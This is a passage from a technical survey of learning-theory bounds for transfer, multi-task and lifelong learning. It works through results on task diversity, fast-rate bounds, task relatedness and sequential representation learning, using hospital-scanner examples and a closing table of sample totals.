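Maurer and colleagues prove two theorems about the error from estimating the representation. For many common classes of feature map, the first gives an error of order 1/√(Tm) on the T training tasks, and the second gives an error of order 1/√T, which does not depend on m, on new tasks from the same environment. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) note in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* that the 1/√T rate cannot be improved under the second theorem's assumptions. A small example shows that this is correct in general, but there is an important special case.

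Suppose hospitals use two makes of scanner and the learner must choose between two feature maps. Map A supports a perfect classifier at hospitals with the first make but is useless at those with the second, where the error rate is 1/2. Map B is the reverse. One make has 55% of the market, but the learner doesn't know which. Even with unlimited scans, each hospital reveals only its own make. After 100 hospitals, a learner that follows the majority picks the wrong map about 16% of the time, which raises its transfer risk by 0.05. Detecting a market lead of g takes on the order of 1/g² hospitals, so for any number of hospitals T, there are environments in which the expected loss from picking the wrong map is of order 1/√T, however many scans m each hospital provides.

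In this example, neither map works for every hospital. Suppose instead that one map does, but one of its features matters at only 1% of hospitals. There is a 37% chance that the feature matters at none of the first T = 100 hospitals. The learner then can't distinguish the right map from one that gets this feature wrong, and the resulting loss is of order 1%, or 1/T. So when a single representation fits all tasks, the unavoidable term can be as small as 1/T, though it still doesn't shrink with m.

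*Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound with this faster rate, which it attributes to the smoothness of the squared loss. The models it studies generate data to match a condition, such as an image to match a text prompt, and all tasks share a representation of the conditions. But the bound also multiplies the error of the best available representation by a constant, which is 2 in one key step. Such a bound is strong when some representation fits nearly all tasks. It would be weak for the two makes of scanner, where the better map has a risk of 0.225 and the bound would allow 0.45.

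### Diversity in place of random tasks

Tripuraneni and colleagues allow the T earlier tasks and the new task to be any fixed tasks, rather than draws from an environment. They assume instead that all tasks have the same input distribution and that one representation, with a suitable prediction layer for each task, generates all the labels apart from noise. The learner fits a representation and T layers jointly to the earlier samples, freezes the representation, and fits one new layer to m_new samples of the new task.

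The remaining condition is task diversity. For a candidate representation h, let a(h) be the extra risk it causes on the earlier tasks, averaged over them, when each uses the best layer available on top of h. Let b(h) be the largest extra risk it causes on any new task that the theorem is meant to cover. The earlier tasks are diverse, with parameter ν, if every candidate h satisfies

b(h) ≤ a(h)/ν.

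(The full definition also allows a small additive error.) This inequality replaces random sampling. In the environment theorems, the only link between old and new tasks is that they come from the same distribution, so the learner has to estimate that distribution from T draws. Diversity supplies the link directly: a representation that serves the earlier tasks well must also serve the new one. The learner then needs only to make a(h) small, and all Tm samples help with that. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess risk on the new task is at most

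(1/ν) · √( [C_rep + T·C_layer] / (Tm) ) + √( C_layer / m_new ),

where C_rep and C_layer measure the complexity of the representations and the layers. The guarantee covers every new task in the permitted class, and not just the average one.

If the layers are linear, a vector of k numbers describes how each task weights the k features, and ν is essentially the smallest eigenvalue of the average of these vectors' outer products. With k = 2 and vectors of length 1, ν is 1/2 if half the tasks use only the first feature and half use only the second. If 99 tasks out of 100 use only the first, ν is 0.01, so 1/ν rises from 2 to 100, and a guarantee of the same strength needs 2,500 times as many samples per task. If no task uses the second feature, ν is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee, since a representation with a wrong second feature fits all the earlier tasks as well as the correct one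 does. The feature that mattered at only 1% of hospitals was a risk of this kind, which the diversity assumption rules out.

For linear representations and squared loss, Du and Hu (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, obtain an excess risk of order

dk/(Tm) + k/m_new.

Ten tasks with 200,000 samples each now give the same first term as 100 tasks with 20,000 each, so more data per task can make up for having fewer tasks. The learner still needs at least k tasks, because fewer can't cover k directions. But k may be 10 when the number of weights in Baxter's condition is 10,000.

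However, nobody can compute ν from the data, because it depends on the true representation and the true layers. Cheng and colleagues say the diversity assumption is hard to verify in practice, and give this as their reason for also proving a result based on an environment. In one of Tripuraneni and colleagues' examples, where the layers are arbitrary increasing curves, they can guarantee only that ν is at least 1/T. With that value, the bound gets worse as the number of tasks grows. They argue that the class of new tasks the bound covers also grows with T.

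Their theorem for logistic regression also requires m to be at least of order d + ln T. With that much data, a learner could have managed each earlier task reasonably well on its own. The benefit goes to the new task, for which on the order of k samples are enough, whereas the standard analysis of learning from scratch gives d. This setting is closer to pretraining on a few large datasets than to learning from a stream of small tasks. Both sample sizes are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't prove forward transfer.

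### What the 2025 bounds add

A sample average fluctuates most when the risk is near 1/2 and very little when it is near 0. Fast-rate bounds exploit this. Instead of the difference between risk and empirical risk, they limit the binary divergence

kl(q|p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

with q the empirical risk and p the true risk. Suppose a theorem guarantees that kl(q|p) is at most 0.01. If the empirical risk is 0, the true risk is then at most 0.010, where the usual square-root bound would allow 0.071. If the empirical risk is 0.30, the two limits are 0.367 and 0.371, so the gain almost disappears.

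Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, use this divergence both within and between tasks. When the risks are small, the rate improves from 1/√m + 1/√T to 1/m + 1/T. With δ = 0.05, no KL term and a true average risk of zero on the earlier tasks, moving from those tasks to a new one adds 0.065 to the bound at T = 100 and 0.0009 at T = 10,000. In Pentina and Lampert's theorem, the same step adds 0.381 and 0.038. The tasks are still independent draws from one environment, and T still limits what the learner can know about a new task.

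Zakerinia and Lampert's main advance concerns tasks with different sample sizes. Suppose eleven hospitals have 1,000 scans each and a twelfth has 10. The usual proof of a fast rate would give all twelve a rate based on the smallest sample size, 10. Ordinary square-root bounds depend on the harmonic mean of the sample sizes, which is 108. Their bounds instead weight each task's divergence by its own sample size, so one small hospital no longer weakens the guarantee for a large one. When sample sizes differ, an average can count either every hospital equally or every scan equally, and they prove bounds for both.

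They computed the bounds for a pretrained image model on tasks that each contained three of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The guaranteed average error fell from 0.307 to 0.270. On the harder CIFAR-100, where the training error was larger, it fell only from 0.595 to 0.591. These figures apply only to the tasks the model trained on.

*A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (Wen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) bounds the expected gap between transfer risk and training risk using mutual information, which measures how much information the learned parameters contain about the data they were learned from. These bounds hold on average over possible datasets, whereas the earlier bounds hold with probability 1 − δ for the dataset at hand. The paper gives their rate as 1/√(Tm), or 1/(Tm) when the learner fits its training data perfectly.

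The 1/√(Tm) bound is consistent with the claim that 1/√T is unavoidable only if the mutual information in its numerator can grow with m. If the two makes of scanner are equally common, a learner that follows the majority has an expected gap of about 0.2/√T, or 0.02 for 100 hospitals, even with unlimited scans. The bound would eventually fall below that gap if its information term did not grow with m. The 1/√(Tm) rate is therefore a reliable guide only where that term stays roughly constant.

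### Which premises fail in a sequence

Tasks that arrive in sequence can be independent draws from a fixed environment, for example if hospitals join in random order from a stable population, but often they aren't. Suppose 100 hospitals belong to ten chains whose members are so alike that each chain is effectively one task. The first stage of Pentina and Lampert's proof then has ten independent observations instead of 100, and its constant rises from 0.381 to 1.206, which makes the bound vacuous. Later PAC-Bayes results allow for dependence between tasks. If a new scanner changes the whole population in the fifth year, Pentina and Lampert's theorem gives no guarantee for the hospitals that join afterwards.

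The theorem's assumption of a fixed training algorithm is a more basic difficulty. The algorithm must take a prior and a sample and treat every task the same way. A continual learner starts its fiftieth task from what it retained from the first 49, so in effect its algorithm changes with each task. The errors it made along the way are therefore not the theorem's R̂(H₁). To compute R̂(H₁) for a proposed hyperposterior H₁, the learner would have to return to all T samples and train on each again with priors drawn from H₁.

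A sequential learner has usually discarded most of those samples, but sometimes a summary of them is enough. In one application, Pentina and Lampert use the bound to learn the centre w of a Gaussian prior over linear predictors. The distance each old task's solution moves from w enters the bound as a quadratic function of w. A learner could add up the coefficients of these functions as tasks arrive and store only about d² numbers, however large T became. But classification error isn't quadratic in w, so computing that part of the bound still requires the old inputs and labels.

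The theorem gives a guarantee for a single T chosen in advance, but a learner facing a sequence of tasks may want one that holds after every task. A union bound provides this by assigning failure probability δ/(T(T + 1)) to the guarantee after T tasks. With the better choice of the free parameter, the first-stage constant at T = 100 then rises from 0.136 to 0.254.

The diversity theorems allow dependent tasks in any order, but the joint fit requires all the earlier samples. They also give no guarantee until the earlier tasks cover all k directions, and a lifelong learner must produce a good predictor for those first tasks too. In their work on lifelong representation learning, Wang and colleagues argue that the learner should start using the shared structure before fully uncovering it, and they give an algorithm that does so for tasks in any order.

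## Measures of how related two tasks are

The environment and diversity theorems describe whole collections of tasks. A company that has just signed up a new hospital may have the narrower question of which earlier hospitals can help with this one. Meng and colleagues list three conditions for transfer: the right source task, room for improvement, and something that carries the old knowledge forward. Choosing a source task requires a measure of how related two tasks are. Theorists have tried a distance between the tasks' distributions, a transformation that turns one task into the other, and a best classifier that both tasks share. Others compare the tasks' best parameters, as *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) does.

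### Distance between distributions

The bound in the 2026 paper on positive knowledge transfer by Wang and colleagues starts from the risk of a classifier h on an old task, then adds the distance between the two data distributions and the disagreement between the two labelling rules. To see why it holds, imagine a hybrid task with January's scans and February's labelling rule. Going from January's task to the hybrid changes only the labels, so the risk of h rises by at most the share of January's scans on which the two rules differ. Going from the hybrid to February's task changes only the scans. That raises the risk by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of scans. (The proof in the paper uses twice this distance, which is more than it needs.)

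Suppose January's hospital takes 80% of its scans on one make of scanner and 20% on another, February's hospital takes half on each, and the hospitals are otherwise identical. The distance is 0.3, so a classifier with a risk of 0.05 in January has a risk of at most 0.35 in February. The true limit is much lower, at 0.125, because even if all its January errors were on the second make, it would get only a quarter of those scans wrong. The risk can rise by the full distance only in less favourable cases. If 20% of February's scans came from a make that January's hospital didn't own, January's data would not constrain the errors on those scans, and the risk could rise by the full 0.2.

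A large distance doesn't imply that transfer fails. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives an example, adapted here to hospital scans. Each scan has a severity score, and the correct label is "COVID-19" above a cut-off of 1/2. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2 at the old hospital, and between 0 and 1 at the new one. The total variation distance is 0.5, and a distance that compares only the error rates of possible cut-offs is still 0.25. Yet every cut-off's error rate at the new hospital is at most twice its error rate at the old one.

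With m = 1,000 noise-free scans from the old hospital, any cut-off that fits them all has an error rate of at most ln(2/δ)/m at that hospital, or 0.0037 for δ = 0.05. Its error rate at the new hospital is therefore at most 0.0074, whereas even the forgiving distance gives a bound of 0.254. This is also real forward transfer, because if the true cut-off were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, no learner trained from scratch on m_new scans could have an expected error rate below 1/(2(m_new + 2)), which is 0.042 for ten scans.

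Wang and colleagues state, citing earlier papers, that tasks with low similarity will produce negative transfer. Their own results are mixed. They split the MiniImageNet photographs into 20 tasks with no classes in common, which they call dissimilar, and their method averaged 74.2% accuracy, against 69.5% when each task had its own network. On CIFAR-100 their method did worse than separate networks, with 77.4% against 79.6%. I would not credit all of the MiniImageNet gain to earlier tasks, because a rival method with no explicit mechanism for transfer also beat the separate networks there. That method, which picks a subnetwork for each task inside a random network, averaged 70.6%.

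### Tasks that are transformations of one another

If February's scanner adds the same small amount to every pixel, the two hospitals may have no images in common. The total variation distance between the tasks is then 1, its maximum, even though subtracting a constant would make them identical. *A Notion of Task Relatedness Yielding Provable Multiple-Task Learning Guarantees* (Ben-David and Borbely, 2008) develops a theory for such cases.

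One definition of relatedness uses a set F of input transformations that contains the inverse of each of its members and the composition of any two. Two tasks are F-related if some f in F turns the inputs of one into the inputs of the other while every label stays the same. F also sorts the candidate classifiers into families, with h and h′ in the same family if h′(x) = h(f(x)) for some f in F.

Suppose a scan consists of 100 measurements, and the classifier compares a weighted sum of them with a cut-off. If scanners differ only by a constant offset in each measurement, F is the set of all shifts. Each family then contains all classifiers that share the same weights, whatever their cut-off. The learner can estimate the weights from the earlier hospitals' data and needs the new hospital's data only to set the cut-off.

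The theory depends on the fact that the lowest risk within a family is the same for every F-related task, because the family contains a classifier that undoes whatever f does to the inputs. In the environment theorems, this lowest risk could vary between hospitals, and F-relatedness removes the penalty of 0.837 that this variation added for a thirteenth hospital in the earlier example.

Benavides-Prado and Riddle (2022), in *A Theory for Knowledge Transfer in Continual Learning*, carry this over to sequences. Their learner receives the family with the lowest average training error on all T earlier samples, where each task uses its own best member. It then picks the member of that family with the fewest errors on the new sample. Their theorem requires

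m_new ≥ (64/ε₁²) · [ 2·d_fam·ln(12/ε₁) + ln(8/δ) ],

m ≥ (88/ε₂²) · [ 2·d(T)·ln(22/ε₂) + ½·ln(8/δ) ] for each earlier task,

and guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the learner's risk on the new task is within 2(ε₁ + ε₂) of the lowest in the full set of classifiers.

Here d_fam is the largest VC dimension of any family. The VC dimension of a set of classifiers is the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. The quantity d(T) plays the same role for each of T tasks that must share a family, and it falls from the VC dimension of the full set towards d_fam as T grows. (The paper prints the same formula for d_fam and d(T), but its discussion treats them as different.)

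For the 100 measurements, the full set has VC dimension 101 and each family has VC dimension 1. With ε₁ = ε₂ = δ = 0.05, the new hospital needs about 411,000 scans for an excess risk of at most 0.2. The same kind of bound, applied to the full set, gives 6.2 million scans for learning from scratch. Standard lower bounds for learning from scratch also grow in proportion to the VC dimension, so this kind of saving is real for hard enough tasks, though the constants make these scan counts far too large for any hospital.

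The gain depends on the families being simpler than the full set, and sometimes they aren't. Suppose the classifier labels a scan positive when one measurement falls inside some interval. The set of all intervals has VC dimension 2. If the hospitals again differ only by shifts, a learner can find the interval's length from the earlier hospitals' data, leaving only its position to learn. But intervals of a fixed length still have VC dimension 2, because they can label two nearby points in all four ways. The theorem then requires at least as much data from the new hospital as learning from scratch would, plus the data from the earlier ones.

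### Does the theorem apply to a sequence?

Benavides-Prado and Riddle present their result as a theory of continual learning, but their definition gives the learner the family that minimises error over all earlier samples jointly. This removes the restriction that makes the setting sequential, since it no longer matters whether the tasks arrived one at a time or all together. They acknowledge that the learner may need some data from previous tasks, and suggest stored examples or generative models.

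With only a few families, a sequential learner could work without keeping old data. For each family, it would keep a running total of the lowest training error that any member achieved on each task, so 100 families would need 100 numbers. This doesn't work when each choice of weights on 100 measurements defines a family, because covering all possible directions even coarsely would take far too many totals to store.

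The paper also has a corollary, which the authors interpret as showing that later tasks benefit more. It compares the learner's risk on the same new task after T earlier tasks and after T + z:

R(after T + z tasks) ≤ R(after T tasks) + ε_T + ε_{T+z}.

If both slack terms are 0.05, the risk could rise from 0.10 to 0.20 without violating this inequality. The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the lowest average training error over T + z tasks is no higher than over the first T. A family that fits one hospital's sample perfectly may not fit samples from two. With independent samples of equal size from F-related tasks, the expected value of this minimum cannot fall as tasks are added, because one family must fit more samples.

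The main theorem implies a corrected inequality with slack 2(ε₁ + ε_{T+z}), since no classifier in the full set can have a risk below the lowest in that set. The same argument works with the two task counts swapped, so it doesn't favour later tasks. The guarantee, however, does improve with experience. In the example with 100 measurements, d(T) falls from 101 for one earlier hospital to 1 once there are more than 100, so a fixed sample from each hospital gives a smaller ε₂. Beyond that point, adding hospitals doesn't improve the guarantee in this theorem.

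In the paper's small experiment, a network with ten hidden units learned noisy versions of three straight lines and the curve y = x² from 30 examples each. Transfer from one line to another raised R², the share of variance explained, from 0.874 to 0.892. Transfer from two lines to the third raised it from 0.896 to 0.914. No run transferred from only one line to that third line, so the experiment doesn't test whether more earlier tasks help more. Transfer from a line to the curve, which the authors call unrelated to the lines, lowered R² from 0.78 to 0.43.

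However, whether the curve is unrelated depends on F. The first line is y = −3x + 10. Replacing x by (10 − x²)/3 turns it into the curve y = x², and this transformation is reversible on the range used, 0 to 10. If F includes it, the two functions belong to the same family. *Learning to Transfer* (2021) notes that with a rich enough set of transformations, all tasks are related to each other. The families then merge into the full set and the saving disappears. A small F keeps the families simple, but few tasks are then related.

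F-relatedness also fails in some easy cases. Because the transformations don't change labels, all related tasks must have the same share of positive cases. If half of January's patients have COVID-19 and a fifth of February's do, no transformation of the scans relates the two tasks. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (2023) allows for this by first changing the class proportions and then applying a linear transformation to the features. Its theorem bounds the loss after these steps by the loss on the original task.

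### A shared best classifier

Hanneke and Kpotufe assume that one classifier h* is the best available for every task, which seems more favourable to the learner. Tasks may still differ in which inputs are common and how noisy the labels are. The learner has T earlier tasks with m samples each and m_new samples from the new task.

They measure how useful an old task is by its transfer exponent ρ. Writing E(h) for the excess risk of h, the old task has exponent ρ if, for some constant C and every candidate h,

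E_new(h) ≤ C · E_old(h)^(1/ρ).

An exponent of ρ = 1 means that old samples are as useful as new ones up to a constant, as in the severity example. More generally, m old samples are about as useful as m^(1/ρ) new ones, so with ρ = 2, 10,000 old samples are about as useful as 100 new ones. An exponent of 2 can arise when the old hospital sees few borderline patients. A misplaced cut-off that affects 10% of cases at the new hospital might affect only 1% at the old one, so the mistake is hard to detect from the old data. In the other direction, the exponent would be 1. An ordinary distance cannot express this difference because it is the same in both directions.

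Another parameter, β, describes the label noise. With β = 1, the excess risk of a learner with m samples from a single task can fall like 1/m. With β = 0, it may fall only like 1/√m. If the learner knew all the exponents, it could sort the tasks from most to least useful and pool the first t of them. Up to constants and logarithms, the best choice of t gives the lowest worst-case excess risk that any learner can achieve,

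min over t of (tm)^(−1/((2−β)ρ̄_t)),

where ρ̄_t is the average exponent of the pooled tasks. Take m = 50 and β = 0, with 20 useful hospitals (ρ = 1) and 980 less useful ones (ρ = 3). The new hospital's own 50 scans give 0.14, pooling the 20 useful hospitals gives 0.03, and pooling all 1,000 gives 0.16.

The no-free-lunch theorem concerns learners that don't know the exponents. If β < 1, m < 2/β − 1 and T is large enough, then for every such learner there are tasks on which its excess risk is at least of order m_new^(−1/(2−β)), the rate achievable from the new data alone. A learner that also knew how the tasks rank by exponent could get the excess risk below any chosen ε.

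As a simplified example, suppose everything depends on the right label for one kind of scan, and each earlier hospital supplies one labelled example. A hundred hospitals always label it correctly, and a million others are right only negligibly more than half the time. The reliable hospitals give the right label a lead of 100 votes, but the others add a random margin with a standard deviation of 1,000, so the majority vote is right only about 54% of the time. A learner that knew which hospitals to trust would always be right, but with one example from each, it cannot tell from the data whether a hospital is reliable or just happened to be right.

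More samples per task make this much harder to sustain. With 50 scans from each hospital, reliable hospitals would stand out, because a coin-toss hospital would produce 50 matching labels about once in 560 trillion cases. The number of uninformative tasks the proof requires contains a factor of 2^(15m), which is about 33,000 for m = 1 and more than 10²²⁵ for m = 50. With 50 scans, the theorem also requires β below 0.04. It is therefore mainly a warning about very long streams of very small tasks. Hanneke and Kpotufe leave open whether larger samples would let a learner work out the ranking for itself.

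At β = 1, pooling all the data is nearly optimal. Pooling also works reasonably well if a fixed fraction of the data comes from useful tasks. Otherwise it can do harm. The paper proves that with β = 0, 50 new scans and at least 20,000 old ones, there are two tasks with the same best classifier for which pooling gives an expected excess risk of at least 1/4. It also proves that training on the new scans alone gives an expected excess risk of order 1/√m_new.

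### When recency can replace a ranking

Given a ranking of tasks by usefulness, Hanneke and Kpotufe's procedure nearly matches the learner that knows the exponents. For each t, it pools the t most useful tasks and keeps every classifier whose training error is close to the lowest. It then returns a classifier that was kept for every t. With high probability, h* is one such classifier, and all of them satisfy the best of the bounds.

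One suggestion for slowly drifting data with one sample per task is to rank samples by age, newest first. The excess risk can then go to zero even if neighbouring distributions always differ by a fixed total variation distance, provided h* never changes and the exponents grow slowly enough.

We can infer from their theorem that, for recency to work in the hospital sequence, the best classifier has to stay the same and older tasks have to be generally less useful than recent ones. Gradual replacement of scanners might meet both conditions. A seasonal pattern would not, because last winter's patients may be more informative about this winter than last summer's are. A sequence in which the latest hospital happens to see few borderline cases would not meet them either.

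Hanneke and Kpotufe point out that mistakes in the order matter mainly when they move a task across the line between tasks worth pooling and the rest. In the example with 20 useful hospitals, it would be enough for the useful hospitals to be the latest 20, in any order. A sequential learner could then keep only their scans and lose little. But if it weren't known that 20 was enough, the learner would have to store a longer history to be safe.

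### What unlabelled data can show

A new hospital's scans often arrive before anyone has labelled them. With enough scans, a learner can estimate how much the new inputs differ from the old ones, for instance by comparing how often pairs of candidate classifiers disagree on each set. Without labels, it cannot estimate how much the labelling rules differ. *Multi-Task Learning with Labeled and Unlabeled Tasks* (2016) observes that the usual ways of sharing information between tasks need at least some labels for each task. Learning a task with no labels requires a further assumption, such as that tasks with similar inputs have similar best classifiers.

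Wang and colleagues rely on something like this in practice. Their similarity detector passes 5% of the new task's training inputs through the network and compares the resulting features with those of earlier tasks. It doesn't use the labels, so reversing every label would not change its result. It also uses a different distance, the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move and can be tiny when the total variation distance is 1. Their bound therefore doesn't justify the detector. As printed, the detector's rule also divides each distance by the total over all earlier tasks, so for the second task the ratio is always 1 and the detector can never classify it as similar to the first.

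A learner can sometimes find the transformation without labels. If the scanners at two hospitals differ only by an offset, the learner can find it by comparing their average measurements, then shift the old cut-off by the same amount. This fails if the mix of patients also differs. Suppose a measurement is 10 units higher in patients with COVID-19, who make up 50% of patients at the first hospital and 20% at the second. The average is then 3 units lower at the second hospital even if the scanners are identical, and the learner would correct for an offset that doesn't exist.

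The transfer exponent depends on excess risks, so in general it requires labels too. If the tasks share a best classifier h*, however, the learner can bound excess risk without labels by running all the classifiers that survived the earlier data on the new scans. Provided h* is among them, the excess risk of any surviving classifier is at most the largest share of new scans on which two of them disagree. In the severity example, the surviving cut-offs all lie close to 1/2, so few new scans fall between them and the bound is small. But if the new hospital's radiologists diagnose COVID-19 only above 0.7, the surviving classifiers will still agree on nearly every scan, yet all of them will misdiagnose about a fifth of the patients.

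## Tasks in arbitrary order that share one representation

A company can seldom tell which earlier hospital most resembles the next one, and its hospitals may not join in random order. One line of work avoids assuming either by letting an adversary choose the tasks and their order, as long as a single k-dimensional representation supports a good predictor for every task. The learner doesn't know this representation at the start, yet must do well even on the first few tasks.

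### Adding a feature only when the old ones fail

This line of work begins with *Efficient Representations for Life-Long Learning and Autoencoding* (Balcan, Blum and Vempala, 2014), which studies half-space tasks like those of Maurer and colleagues. Each task is a direction in d dimensions, and all T directions lie in an unknown k-dimensional subspace. The labels contain no noise. The learner may keep its classifiers, but it discards a task's labelled data when it moves to the next task.

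The learner learns the first task's direction from scratch and stores it as a feature. On each later task, it looks for a combination of its stored features with an error rate of at most ε. If it finds one, it uses that combination. If not, it learns the task from scratch in all d dimensions and stores the new direction as another feature.

The stored directions are approximate, and small errors in them can produce a badly wrong subspace. Suppose two true directions lie in a horizontal plane, 0.1 radians apart. The learner estimates the second exactly, but its estimate of the first lies 0.01 radians directly above the second. Both estimates are within 0.11 radians of the truth, yet the plane through them is vertical.

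The algorithm avoids this because it stores a direction only when the existing features can't reproduce it. Suppose each stored direction is accurate to within an angle ε_acc and lies at least γ away from the span of the earlier ones. If ε_acc is small enough compared with γ²/k, Balcan and colleagues prove that the learned subspace is within 2k·ε_acc/γ of the true one. Here γ is of order ε, so the learner needs an ε_acc of order ε²/k. It learns at most k tasks this accurately, at a cost of about d/ε_acc samples each. Without constants and logarithms, the total is

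dk²/ε² + kT/ε.

Learning the T tasks separately takes at least on the order of dT/ε samples for hard enough directions. Because this is a lower bound, the comparison proves forward transfer in the sequential setting, whereas the half-space result of Maurer and colleagues proved it only offline. The sequential learner needs fewer samples when d is much larger than k and T is much larger than k²/ε.

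The theorem requires each task's inputs to come from a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian, with the inputs scaled to have the same spread in every direction. Different tasks may have different distributions from this family. For such inputs, a classifier's error rate is proportional, up to constants, to the angle between its direction and the true one. The true directions may lie near a k-dimensional subspace instead of exactly in it.

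A small number of failures is not guaranteed for other kinds of task. Balcan and colleagues also consider rules such as "positive if features 3, 8 and 20 are all present", built from k shared pieces. Even when each piece contains a feature that no other piece has, their upper bound on the number of tasks learned from scratch is d² + k, which is about a million for d = 1,000.

### How accurate must the stored features be?

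Cao, Liu and Vempala (2021), in *Provable Lifelong Learning of Representations*, show that essentially the same algorithm works with much less accurate features. An ε_acc of order ε/√k is enough. For ε = 0.1 and k = 10, that is about 0.03, where the earlier analysis required 0.001. The total falls to

(dk^1.5 + kT)/ε.

In exchange, the learner may store somewhat more than k features, on the order of k·log(log(k)/ε). The proof considers every subspace consistent with the stored features, and the set of vectors in the true subspace that all of these candidates approximate well. This set grows whenever the learner meets a task it can't solve and stores that task's direction. Each time, the volume of the largest ellipsoid inside the set increases by at least 30%. Because that volume is bounded, the learner can store only a limited number of features.

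Cao and colleagues also propose a refinement step, which replaces the stored features with a smaller subspace that lies close to all of them. It needs no new data and keeps the number of features below 2k in the linear case. Refinement does not change the order of the sample bound, so its proven benefits are a smaller representation and a logarithmic factor. In their simulation with d = 100, k = 5 and 100 tasks of 200 samples each, it also improved average and worst accuracy.

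The lower bound shows that the k^1.5 factor can't be improved for learners that learn single tasks by calling a black box, which may return any direction within the requested error. Suppose the first k tasks are the axes of the shared subspace, and the box makes an error of ε_acc on each, always in the same outside direction. On a later task that mixes all k axes equally, the errors add up to √k·ε_acc. With k = 100, errors of 0.01 become an error of 0.1. To keep the later error within ε, each axis must be learned to within ε/√k, which takes d√k/ε samples, or dk^1.5/ε for all k axes. Learning one mixed task accurately doesn't help with the others, because the box can return a direction that was already in the learned subspace.

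The paper's discussion describes this as a bound for any lifelong learning algorithm, which is too broad. A learner that keeps data and refits several tasks jointly does not call such a black box, and ordinary estimation errors rarely all point in the same direction. The construction also uses about 2^(k/2) tasks. For k = 100, that is about 10¹⁵ tasks, so the kT term is larger than the dk^1.5 term unless d exceeds about 10¹⁴.

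Cao and colleagues list the best earlier offline bounds as (dk² + kT)/ε, which is higher than their own bound for sequences. Learning tasks in sequence can't be easier than learning them offline, since an offline learner could always work through its tasks one at a time. The offline bounds come from different proofs under different assumptions.

### Test first, refit only after a failure

Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper on lifelong representation learning allows noisy labels and very general classes of representations and prediction layers. The learner must know κ, the lowest risk attainable on the current task. The algorithm has four steps.

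1. On the first task, the learner draws a large sample, fits a representation and a prediction layer together, and stores the sample.

2. On each later task, it freezes the representation, draws a small sample and fits only a new prediction layer.

3. If the empirical risk is at most κ + ¾ε, the learner outputs this predictor, keeps the representation and moves on.

4. Otherwise, it draws a large sample from the task and adds it to memory. It then refits a single representation, with a separate layer for each stored task, to all the data in memory, and outputs the new predictor for the current task.

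The small sample is large enough that, with high probability, the true and empirical risks differ by at most ε/4 for every layer. A predictor that passes the test therefore has an excess risk of at most ε, and its task adds nothing to the memory. If the test fails, every layer on top of the current representation has an excess risk above ε/2.

The test sample is small only when the representation is much more complex than the layers. The earlier offline example had a million candidate feature maps and 100 candidate layers. With 100 tasks, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound give a test sample of about 10,300 scans per hospital, because the test must measure risk to within ε/4. Learning each task from scratch, with all 100 million classifiers as candidates, would take only about 5,300 scans.

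### The task-eluder dimension

The resources the learner needs depend on how many times the test can fail. Wang and colleagues bound this number with the task-eluder dimension, which is the greatest number of tasks that can each reveal something new about the shared representation. They adapted it from the eluder dimension, a measure used in the theory of sequential decisions.

For the formal definition, fix the true representation h and a sequence of tasks built on it. For any other representation g, let e_i(g) be the lowest excess risk that a prediction layer on top of g can attain on task i. Task n is ε-independent of its predecessors if there is some g with

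e_1(g) + … + e_{n−1}(g) ≤ ε and e_n(g) > ε/2.

In other words, g works well on all the earlier tasks taken together but fails on task n. The task-eluder dimension Ξ is the length of the longest sequence in which every task is ε-independent of those before it, for the worst choice of h.

This caps the number of refits because the learner's representation can serve as g. After a refit, the representation's total excess risk on the stored tasks is at most ε with high probability. If the test then fails on a new task, the representation's excess risk on that task is above ε/2, so the task is ε-independent of the stored ones. Each failure therefore adds a task to an ε-independent sequence, which can contain at most Ξ tasks. The argument doesn't depend on the order in which tasks arrive, so an adversary may choose the order.

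The learner doesn't need to know Ξ in advance. It can start with a guess of 1 and, whenever the number of failures exceeds the guess, double the guess, clear the memory and start again. The number of refits is still at most of order Ξ.

For finite classes, Ξ is at most twice the smaller of the number of representations and the number of layers. Each failure uses more than half of a wrong representation's total allowance of ε, so two failures rule it out. With a million representations and 100 layers, Ξ is at most 200. For linear representations with k features, Wang and colleagues prove that Ξ is at most of order k·log(1/ε). Each independent task must involve a combination of features that the earlier tasks didn't cover well, and there are only k directions to cover.

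The definition limits the total of the earlier excess risks. Wang and colleagues show that limiting each one separately fails. Suppose the same task arrives repeatedly, and g has an excess risk of 0.7ε on it. With separate limits, every repetition would count as a new independent task, because 0.7ε is below ε and above ε/2. With a limit on the total, two repetitions already add up to 1.4ε, which rules g out.

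Using the total requires more data, because each refit must bring the summed excess risk of all stored tasks below ε, rather than just the excess risk of each task. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an intermediate condition would need fewer samples.

### How many samples the learner saves

Let C_rep and C_layer again measure the complexity of the representations and the layers. Up to constants and logarithms, the learner achieves an excess risk of at most ε on every task, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a total of

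T·C_layer/ε² + Ξ²·(C_rep + Ξ·C_layer)/ε²

samples. The first term pays for the tests and the second for the refits. The second also bounds the number of samples in memory, which therefore doesn't grow with T, apart from logarithms.

In the linear case, C_layer is k, C_rep is dk and Ξ is about k. The total becomes

(kT + dk³)/ε²,

against dT/ε² for T separate regressions by the same kind of analysis. The two are equal when T = dk³/(d − k). With d = 1,000 and k = 10, this is about 1,010 tasks. After 100 tasks, the lifelong learner's total is ten times higher than the separate learners'. After 10,000 tasks it is nine times lower, and with very many tasks it approaches one hundredth.

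The table gives the totals in millions of samples for d = 1,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, without constants or logarithms. The first three columns of totals are for noiseless classification and the last two are for noisy regression.

| Tasks, T | Balcan and colleagues | Cao and colleagues | Separate, noiseless | Wang and colleagues | Separate, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.33 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
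| 1,000 | 10.1 | 0.42 | 10 | 101 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 11.0 | 1.3 | 100 | 110 | 1,000 |

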